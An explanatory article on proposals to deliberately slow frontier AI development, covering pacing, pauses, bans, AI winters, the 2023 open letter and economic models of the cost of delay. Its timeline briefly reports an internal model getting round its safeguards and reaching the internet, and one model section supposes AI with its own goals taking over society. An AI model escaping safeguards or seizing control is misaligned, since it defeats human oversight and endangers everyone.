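# Would deliberately slowing AI progress be a good idea, and who would benefit?

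## What a deliberate slowdown is and how it differs from an AI winter

A deliberate slowdown of artificial intelligence is any intentional reduction in how fast companies develop or release the most capable AI systems. It can be as mild as a two-week wait before a company uses a new model in its own research, or as severe as a worldwide halt. People who want a slowdown mostly fear that AI is improving faster than anyone can make it safe or adapt to it. Opponents answer that the benefits of AI would come later and that rivals abroad would not wait. Some add that a slowdown would protect the companies already in the lead.

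A deliberate slowdown would apply to frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. Because the frontier moves, any rule about it needs a threshold. In 2023 campaigners set theirs at GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) instead refers to AIs "above a specified capability level", which somebody would have to measure. A limit on compute, the computing power that trains and runs models, is easier to check, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to get more capability from the same chips.

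### Four proposals that often pass for one

Pacing means continuing to develop AI at a limited speed so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, made the word prominent in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align a model (make it behave as its developers intend) and safeguard it, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan would bind Anthropic first, by its own promise, then the other frontier companies in democratic countries, and finally, if governments can agree, companies everywhere. Pacing has no natural end date. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes it as choosing a speed, faster when security and resilience look adequate and slower when they do not.

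Leicht also complains that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice, and the wide differences among the more concrete drafts support him. One option from Lifland and colleagues would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for improving its models in private. Another would let companies use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after its training ended. A third would cap risk directly, with independent assessors judging whether a company stays below, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. That limit is less strict than it sounds, since 1% a month compounds to about 11% over a year.

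A pause is a temporary halt, voluntary or required by law, to training or releasing models above some level. Proposals differ most in what would end the pause. The blogger Scott Alexander sorted them in *Pause For Thought*, his account of a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous. A simple pause ends on a set date. A "surgical" pause starts just before AI becomes dangerous and ends before the leader loses its lead, so a leader two years ahead could stop for slightly less than two years. A regulatory pause ends once a working agency exists to vet new models. A total stop has no planned end, though Alexander doubted that one could last more than a few decades, because better methods and cheaper chips would eventually let almost anyone train frontier models.

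A pause still had serious supporters in late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano wants one until alignment and security are much better. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says he would pause AI research at once and use the time to seek a deal with China. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. Dario Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

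A conditional ban on superintelligence would prohibit building it but leave today's AI products alone. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, published the best-known version in October 2025. Its preamble, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build such a system safely and controllably, and also "strong public buy-in". To work, it would have to bind every developer in every country. Its weak point is that a company may not know in advance which training run will produce superintelligence.

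Some limits apply only to release. A company can train whatever it likes but can't sell a model until it passes certain tests. The legislative proposal on frontier model testing that Amodei published with an essay in June 2026 is one example. These rules don't cover a model that is never sold, so its owner can still use it in-house to help build the next one. That matters because many advocates now worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors.

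### The levers

A government that wants to limit training can cap the compute or the capability of new models, or dictate how companies divide their compute between uses. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already do this with little preparation. If releases required approval, a regulator would examine each new model before the public gets it, roughly as happens with medicines.

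Of the ways to slow AI progress, controlling the supply of chips has the most effect across borders. States can track advanced chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that will not cooperate. Amodei supports three chip bills, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The bills are part of Amodei's answer to the worry that China would race ahead while American companies slowed.

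Refusing permits for data centres is a less targeted way to slow AI, because it blocks uses such as running a hospital's software along with the training of frontier models. It also has no effect until the data centre would have opened. Companies could instead agree among themselves to go slower, which needs no new agency. But each would fear that the others would cheat, and competition law may forbid the agreement. Amodei himself calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging".

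### The two AI winters

An AI winter is a collapse of funding and interest after AI fails to meet expectations. The phrase dates from 1984, when leading researchers Roger Schank and John McDermott warned of a chain reaction, like a nuclear winter, in which pessimism among researchers would spread to the press, funders would cut back severely, and serious research would end. Some people now use the phrase loosely to include a deliberate slowdown, which is different because people choose it.

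The first AI winter is usually dated from 1974 to 1980. It followed ambitious promises from researchers, such as Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1966 a committee of scientists published a sceptical report on machine translation, and the US government later cut funding for the subject dramatically. In 1973 James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that discoveries in AI had not had the promised impact in any part of the field, and the British government ended its support for AI research at most universities.

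It is doubtful that this amounted to a winter. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* that the AI community grew steadily through the decade. In lecture slides, he reports that membership in the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the American computer scientists' society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, and figures from an American society reveal little about British departments, but a near tripling is hard to reconcile with a general collapse.

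The second winter, usually dated 1987 to 1993, is less in dispute. Governments and companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. The US Department of Defense spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response to a Japanese programme. Expert systems failed to scale, and the market for Lisp machines, costly workstations built to run AI programs, collapsed. Research continued, however. In *Between the Booms*, his history of this period, Haigh finds that AI became more pluralistic because the loss of faith in the dominant approaches left room for new ideas.

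### Why a funding collapse is not a chosen slowdown

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an early case for taking the idea seriously, counts a general decline in funding as one way of slowing AI. That is reasonable if the only question is how fast AI advances, but nobody decides to have an AI winter. It happens when many funders and investors each conclude that AI is not worth the money, usually because it has disappointed them. A deliberate slowdown is a decision by a company, a group of companies or a government, usually because they are worried by how well AI is working.

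A deliberate slowdown also differs from an AI winter in what gets cut. In a winter, investors who have lost faith drop whatever looks least likely to make money. Research into the safety of systems that do not yet exist is easy to drop, so it survives only if someone is still willing to fund it. A deliberate slowdown can cut the training of more capable models first and keep everything else, as the split of 70% for customers and 25% for safety would do, and the plan can require that safety work continue.

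Some people concerned about AI safety would welcome an AI winter because any delay gives researchers and lawmakers more time. The counterargument is that a winter would also leave safety advocates with less money and influence. Many donors to safety work hold their wealth in AI shares, so they would give less when those shares fell. People who had warned of powerful AI by 2030 would look like alarmists, and legislators would lose their sense of urgency. The companies founded to build human-level AI would probably keep trying, on smaller budgets.

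The strength of this reply depends on what caused the winter. If AI had reached a real technical limit, the danger would have receded along with the credibility of those who warned of it, and the loss would matter less. A financial crash while the underlying methods kept improving would be worse, because the risk would return after the people working on it had dispersed.

### The 2023 open letter

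The first prominent public request for a slowdown came in March 2023. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. Governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. Work on other AI would continue. The institute wrote of "a long AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had, rather than a winter.

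The open letter's signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the critic Gary Marcus. The Decoder also counted three researchers from Google's DeepMind among the early signatories. Bengio's institute, Mila, publicised his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The number of signatures later reached 31,810. Fortune (2023) immediately pointed out that the letter demanded a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it.

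When the six months were up, The Guardian (2023) reported that the letter had failed to secure a pause. Google had announced in May that it was training its next large model, Gemini, and in July Musk, who had signed the letter, had launched his own AI company, xAI. Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, said he had never expected the companies to stop and that their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

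The organisers of the debate that Alexander described could find nobody to argue for a six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter asking for it. They thought companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. They also expected chips to keep improving during the pause, creating an overhang, unused potential that could cause a sudden jump once training resumed. And they thought the most careful companies were the most likely to comply, and would therefore lose ground to the rest.

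Amodei later objected that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so the extra time would have been wasted. His company would have had to stop, but the argument does not depend on his motives, and it also explains how he could reject a slowdown in 2023 and ask for one in 2026. Since nobody paused, the episode is no evidence about what a pause would have achieved. It does suggest that companies racing one another will not stop in response to a voluntary request with no means of checking compliance and no penalty for ignoring it.

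### Timeline to December 2026

- **March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute published its letter.
- **September 2023.** The six months ended without a pause.
- **October 2025.** The same institute called for a conditional ban on superintelligence.
- **28 July 2026.** More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, should one become necessary, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The text, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, speaks of an "option to buy time". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) observed that a cause once led by sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres now had champions among the companies' co-founders and chief scientists.
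- **September 2026.** Amodei published his first pacing essay, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, covered on 12 September. In the same month OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet.
- **5 November 2026.** ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) carried an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.
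- **30 November 2026.** Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It also adopted a trial 14-day wait before using any model that advances the frontier for research into making later models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a legal speed limit and noted that a White House accord already favoured steps like his first one.
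- **1 December 2026.** Lifland replied that this was not enough and called for an outright pause.

### Whose gains and losses matter

Companies at the frontier would move more slowly and might lose sales, but their position might also become harder to challenge. Companies behind them could use the time to catch up, unless the rules held them back too. Some of these companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt, and the rules might be stricter or looser for these than for closed models. Customers want lower prices and better products. Workers whose jobs AI threatens would have longer to adjust, while others would wait longer for the work and income it might bring.

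Patients could lose the most from delay. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. States, above all the United States and China, have to consider their security and standing against rivals. Later generations have no say in the decision but would inherit either the benefits of AI or the results of a catastrophe.

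## Models that weigh the cost of delay against the risk of catastrophe

Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of whether to delay powerful AI. Most of these models weigh the deaths that occur while the world waits against the chance that the AI kills everyone once it is running. A short example can show the same tradeoff.

### The break-even for a one-year wait

Suppose that safe AI would end ordinary death, that 0.75% of people die each year, and that launching today carries a 20% chance of killing everyone. If the launch happens now, a person alive today has an 80% chance of surviving it. If it happens a year from now, that person has to live through the year and then survive the launch. Writing p for the risk after the wait, the two choices are equally good when

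(1 − 0.0075) × (1 − p) = 0.80

The solution is p = 19.4%, so a one-year wait helps people now alive only if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points. Each assumption is open to doubt, and some affect the result much more than others.

| Change to the example | Cut in risk that justifies the wait |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 points |
| Launching today carries a 5% risk | 0.7 points |
| Launching today carries a 50% risk | 0.4 points |
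| Safe AI would prevent only half of ordinary deaths | 0.3 points |
| A catastrophe would kill half of humanity | 1.4 points |
| The wait lasts ten years | 6.3 points |
| The person is a healthy 20-year-old, with a 0.07% chance of dying within the year | 0.06 points |
| The person is old or ill, with a 10% chance of dying within the year | 8.9 points |

To be worthwhile, a year's delay has to cut the risk of catastrophe by a similar number of percentage points whatever the launch risk, but that cut is a much smaller share of a high risk. The delay has to remove a seventh of a 5% risk but less than a hundredth of a 50% risk. People who think that launching AI is very dangerous can therefore justify waiting even if they have only modest hopes for safety research.

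The example also assumes that waiting a year carries no risks of its own. A 0.1% chance that a war or an engineered disease kills everyone during that year would raise the break-even by about 0.1 percentage points.

### Bostrom's timing model

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on human extinction, models the same choice in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison, because people will die anyway if they don't build superintelligence. He counts only people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for another paper.

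His simplest calculation compares launching at once with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. That 97% limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

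Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. Safety work reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year, while people go on dying at a rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. The date that gives people the most expected years of life has an exact solution:

wait = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk declines. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is then ln(1.07)/0.105 years, or about eight months. If the calculated wait is negative, launching at once is best.

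| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(A reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noticed that Bostrom's own table mistakenly has 14.3 years in the top right corner.) Long waits are worthwhile only when the risk is high and safety research is slow but still making progress, because fast research would soon finish the job and waiting achieves nothing if the research is hopeless.

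Rearranging the formula shows that the wait ends when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), whatever the initial risk. With 10% progress a year, this threshold is 18.6%, so the best policy in this model is to launch superintelligence with nearly a one in five chance of human extinction, because waiting another year would lower the risk by less than two percentage points while 2.5% of people died. With 50% progress a year, the threshold is 3.4%.

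The 2.5% death rate overstates the harm of a short wait. A constant rate of 2.5% gives people 40 more years on average, but real death rates start low and climb with age, and only about 0.75% of the world's people will die in the next year. Putting 0.75% into the formula lengthens the wait from eight months to eleven years. Eleven years is an overestimate, because people would age during the wait, but even a rate of 1.25% gives about six and a half years.

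Some of Bostrom's refinements lengthen the recommended wait, and others shorten it. With a 50% risk of catastrophe and 10% progress in safety research, the wait is 9.4 years in the basic model. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens it to 11.3 years, because discounting shrinks the value of distant centuries but barely changes how much dying soon matters. If life after AI is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years, and adding some risk aversion raises it to 8.4. The changes are larger when safety research is slow. With the same 50% risk but 1% progress, the best choice is to launch immediately in the basic model and to wait 29 years with discounting.

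In a fuller version of the model, safety research speeds up once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, because researchers can then test the real system. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years after that and 2% from then on. If AGI is five years away and today's risk is 20%, the best pause after it arrives is about nine months. If today's risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. When the world can also speed up the arrival of AGI, doing so is often best in this model. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the world should hurry to AGI and then pause briefly before releasing it fully.

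That advice depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress. Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in his results because he assumes safety research slows down at those points. The burst is plausible, but nobody has seen how fast safety research goes once AGI exists.

Bostrom also adds safety tests whose results arrive during the pause. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Testing improved the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios, by 0.06% to 3.6%. To get this benefit in reality, the people in charge would have to act on a failed test.

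### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work might move to less careful developers or less cooperative states, or into the military if the rules exempted national security. Better chips and algorithms could build up during the pause, ready for use when it ended, or a temporary pause could become permanent. Enforcing a pause might require controls that push the world towards totalitarianism. A pause that came too early, or warnings followed by no disaster, could leave people unwilling to listen to later warnings. A pause could also prolong the period in which the world has dangerous AI but lacks the better AI that might protect it.

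One reader replied that most of this list describes failed pauses, and that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. That is true of several items, but a government can only attempt a pause, so it should take the chance of failure into account. Bostrom gives no probabilities, and his equations leave these harms out. His list can help in evaluating a proposal, but it doesn't show that pausing is worse than going ahead.

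He compares kinds of pause and thinks the least harmful is for the leading developer to use some of its lead to work on safety, since that needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. He thinks the lead is only a few months, whoever has it. A government moratorium could last longer but raises the risks of militarisation and bureaucracy. A global ban could stop work from moving abroad, but it is the most likely to become permanent, because AI development would have nowhere left to continue.

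### Objections to Bostrom

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds its conclusions reckless. He calls the passage that limits the analysis to people now alive a kind of deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom tell critics that the recommendations are not his own, only what that moral view implies. He also objects that the model counts the length and quality of people's lives but ignores most of what they want. He expects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a thousand-year life. He is also shocked that Bostrom does not mention consent, and would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

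The objection about consent is strong, but it concerns who should decide and doesn't show that the calculations are wrong. Similarly, a surgeon who calculates a patient's odds correctly may still have no right to operate without the patient's consent.

Jan Kulveit commented on the forum version that people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered and had studied it as one part of a more complicated ethics. He added that a 97% risk is not "acceptable". The figure is only the point where life expectancy stops rising under the simplest assumptions.

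Another commenter doubted that everyone would get the longer life. If only one person in ten lived to 1,400, average life expectancy would still rise to 176 years and the go/no-go limit would be 77%, but any risk would be a loss for the other nine. A third commenter feared outcomes worse than death, which the model leaves out, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Bostrom notes that misaligned AI might leave some people alive, which would raise the tolerable risk.

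Several commenters complained that Bostrom treats superintelligence as almost the only route to longer life. He does test what happens if ordinary death rates fall sharply without it, and the best pause gets longer. In one scenario with AGI already available, a 50% risk of catastrophe and a 3% discount rate, it grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to go slower.

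### Jones and the value of getting richer

Bostrom's case for speed comes mainly from longer lives, whereas the economist Charles Jones first considered gains in wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how long a planner who wants the greatest total well-being should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might end humanity. In his basic example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. The planner can stop at any time and keep the wealth gained so far.

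The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones uses a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

Here c is consumption, and γ measures how fast the value of additional consumption falls as c rises. When γ is 1, the function becomes ū + ln c. Jones chooses the constant ū so that a year of life today is worth about six times a year's consumption.

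If one more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and brings a 1% chance of losing everything, the planner should continue as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and the planner should stop once the ratio reaches ten.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
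|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

Small changes in preferences move the tolerable risk from one in three to one in fifty. If the yearly risk were 2%, the planner would stop when the value-of-life ratio reached five. That ratio is already six, so the planner would never start, whatever the value of γ.

Longer lives change the result because they aren't subject to the diminishing returns of extra wealth. When γ is 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven. When γ is 3, the maximum justifiable risk is one in thirteen. If later years count as much as earlier ones, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles their lifetime utility at any γ, which would justify a risk of up to 50%. The case for taking large risks with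 AI therefore depends much more on its potential to extend lives than on economic growth.

Jones's model assumes that society can make a collective decision about AI, as *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma model* stresses. Its planner also has no way to make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added that option and corrected an error in the code in August 2025. With the correction, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

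### A planner who might refuse altogether

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They study transformative AI, meaning AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. In their good scenario, the AI shares human goals and the economy grows as fast as the supply of computers and robots. In the bad scenarios, AI with its own goals takes over society's main decisions, and humanity dies out, either immediately or later. They expect any takeover to be irreversible.

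With realistic risk aversion, they find that a planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction. If nobody could eliminate the risk, the planner "may even prefer to refrain" from building the technology. This result fails only when utility rises without limit as people get richer, as in Jones's case with γ equal to 1. Even then, the planner would pay a remarkable amount for safety.

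The gains in their good scenario come from economic growth, where extra benefits shrink fastest. Adding a cure for ageing would make the planner willing to accept more risk, for the same reason as in Jones's model. Their main conclusion, that the world spends far too little on AI safety, supports a slowdown only if safety work needs more time, since more money might buy some of the same protection without delay.

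### People now alive and people not yet born

Future generations would lose very little from a year's delay. If humanity could last another million years, delaying safe AI by a year would lose about a millionth of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. The delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, roughly 1/6,000 of the reduction needed to break even for people now alive. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be right on this view if they make extinction less likely.

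In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even bigger gambles.

Even a little concern for later generations can greatly lengthen the optimal delay in Bostrom's basic model. One commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk and 10% progress, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years, and those people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. The recalculated waits in the table were all at least four years.

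Whether people care that much is disputed. Oliver Habryka, another commenter, argued that almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe even if everyone now alive lived happily. A critic of that view pointed to falling birth rates, weak action on climate change, and a survey in which people who were simply asked about human extinction did not find it uniquely bad. Bostrom thinks governments come closer to serving only their current citizens than to counting all possible future people equally. All three could be right, since people may care about the future and still do little for it.

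Concern for future generations favours delay only if delay lowers the total danger over time. Bostrom cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner suggesting that humanity is in a dangerous period, able to build doomsday technologies but too poor to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period and improve the chance of long-run survival, even while raising near-term risk.

Among people now alive, the old and the sick have the most to lose from waiting. In the break-even example, anyone with more than a 20% chance of dying within the year would do better with an immediate launch, even if the wait made AI perfectly safe. Bostrom adds the poor, who on average die earlier and have less to lose in a catastrophe. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off should therefore want AI sooner. People who think life beyond about 70 adds little would wait longer, because on that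 view the young have the most at stake. Bostrom rejects that view, partly because of a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

Delaying AI could do enormous harm to patients. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. But a delay would not necessarily harm the people who are dying now. Bostrom notes, in discussing AI that falls short of AGI, that new treatments usually need clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. If AI launched today would lead to cures in five years, then with a one-year delay those cures would come too late for people who die in the sixth year from now. A patient with six months to live would die before the cures arrived either way. A delay limited to the most dangerous systems would also do less harm if existing AI could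 go on helping medical research.

### Where the numbers come from

These models can rank the choices, but their inputs include the risk, the speed of safety research and the value of a longer life, which someone has to estimate separately. In Bostrom's basic model with 10% progress, a person who puts the risk at 5% should launch now, while one who puts it at 50% should wait more than nine years. People who accept the model's reasoning can therefore still disagree about what to do because they estimate the risk differently.

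The speed of safety research is just as uncertain, and experiments and experience will have to show whether extra time makes AI safer. The answer may also depend on how people use the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents one of a group of models in which developers learn as they build AI, so a halt can leave them with less to learn from.

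## Models of the right speed when society learns and workers adjust

A government can also choose how fast AI spreads and change the speed as evidence comes in. Bostrom and Jones mostly treat the danger of AI as known in their models. Other economists assume that nobody knows at first how harmful the technology is, and ask how quickly to adopt it while society finds out. Others leave catastrophe aside and ask how fast automation should go when displaced workers need years to find new work.

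### Waiting for evidence when some sectors cannot turn back

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to remove language models even after learning that the models harm students.

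In this model, society learns simply by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance of arriving each year, so every quiet year makes it less likely that there will be one at all. A sector should switch once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

N − O > µλη × [O/(ρ − g₀) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g₁)]

N and O, the sector's output with the new and old technologies, grow at rates g₁ and g₀. µ is the probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket adds up a stuck sector's future losses, discounted at rate ρ, when the harm is δ times the new technology's output. As µ falls, more sectors pass the test, starting with the least harmful, so the best path is gradual.

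The surprising result is that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. The harm grows with the technology's power, so a fast-improving one does more damage if society cannot get rid of it. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits are far in the future.

In the main example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors would be stuck, and the harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Their rule gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

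| Years from the start | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

This ordering is fragile because a growth rate of 3.8% is so close to the 4% discount rate that distant harms count very heavily. With a 5% discount rate, the same formula implies that the faster technology reaches every sector after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36. The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), also states that faster growth slows adoption only if the damage is large. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

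The case for some regulation is stronger. Firms that bear only part of the damage they cause will adopt the technology too early, and the most harmful sectors may adopt it first. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know the damage in each. A cruder rule would keep the technology out of high-risk sectors until a set date and let low-risk sectors choose freely. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some rule of this kind is always better than leaving firms alone, provided that firms in every sector bear only part of the harm they cause and the sectors are otherwise alike.

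### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assumed, mainly for simplicity, that society learns equally fast however few sectors use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans shows that the right speed of adoption depends heavily on this assumption. In Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the chance of discovering a harm is zero when nobody uses the technology and rises with use. If AI is harmful and a quarter of its possible users have it, there is a one in four chance that the harm is discovered in a given period.

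The model has two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit b in each and costs d if AI is harmful, where d is larger than b. The probability that AI is harmful is µ, and β is the weight on the second period. If society can abandon AI after seeing harm, full adoption is worthwhile when

b − µd + β(1 − µ)b > 0

The last term is the second-period benefit, which society enjoys only if AI proves harmless. Suppose that b is 1, d is 4 and β is 0.9. Without any learning, AI is worth adopting only if the chance of harm is below 25%. With learning, the limit rises to 39%, because a bad first period can be worth accepting for the information. (The cut-off in Gans's January 2024 draft has a sign error and would give 61%.)

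Irreversibility pulls the other way. The table gives the best level of first-period use with the same numbers.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 26% | None | 100% | 47% |
| 35% | None | 100% | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

When adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimist more careful and can lead a mild pessimist to run a trial. If researchers can discover harms in a laboratory, there is no longer a case for adopting early, and optimists should wait if they could not reverse adoption.

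Which kind of learning applies depends on the harm. Laboratory tests work for drugs and building materials because these behave much the same way outside the lab. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. People adapt to a technology in ways that a short trial can't capture.

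Gans's argument is strong for harms that society can notice and repair, which are the ones he mainly addresses, but weak for a loss of control over AI, where the evidence might arrive at the same time as the catastrophe. It also applies more to limits on release than to limits on training. During a training pause, people could keep using and learning from existing models, and would miss only what they could have learned from stronger ones.

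### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning. Some facts emerge as a company scales up a technology, and others, such as slow side effects, emerge only with time. The company can raise the level of the technology but never lower it. It cares less about harm than society does, or gains more from success, and it may know things that the regulator does not.

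Suppose a technology is worth 1 a year to society if it is good and does 2 a year of harm if it is bad. There is a 70% chance it is good, waiting a year would reveal which it is, and the next year counts for 0.9 as much as this one. Launching now is worth 0.19 to society over two years, while waiting and then launching only a good technology is worth 0.63. A company that pays for half the harm would expect 0.76 from launching now and 0.63 from waiting, so it would launch now.

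The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model begins by working out what it would do if it ran the company itself with only its own information. It chooses the levels ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … that give the highest value of

E[V(µ₁, ℓ₁) + βV(µ₂, ℓ₂) + β²V(µ₃, ℓ₃) + …], with no level lower than the one before

Here E is the expected value, V is society's benefit, µ is the current belief about whether the technology is good, and β discounts later periods. The regulator then sets these levels as a cap. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. The cap can rise quickly after good news and stay unchanged after bad news.

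Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case across everything the company might privately learn and all the preferences their model allows. The company is never more cautious than society, so any reason it has to go slower than the cap is one society would share, and the regulator can leave it free to slow down. In their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), where learning came only from doing, they recommended a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experiments.

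A company might change its behaviour now to influence the rules it will face later, and a regulator might regret a promise once circumstances change. Of the rules with the best worst-case outcome, the moving cap is the only one the regulator would always want to keep when the technology has a finite number of levels.

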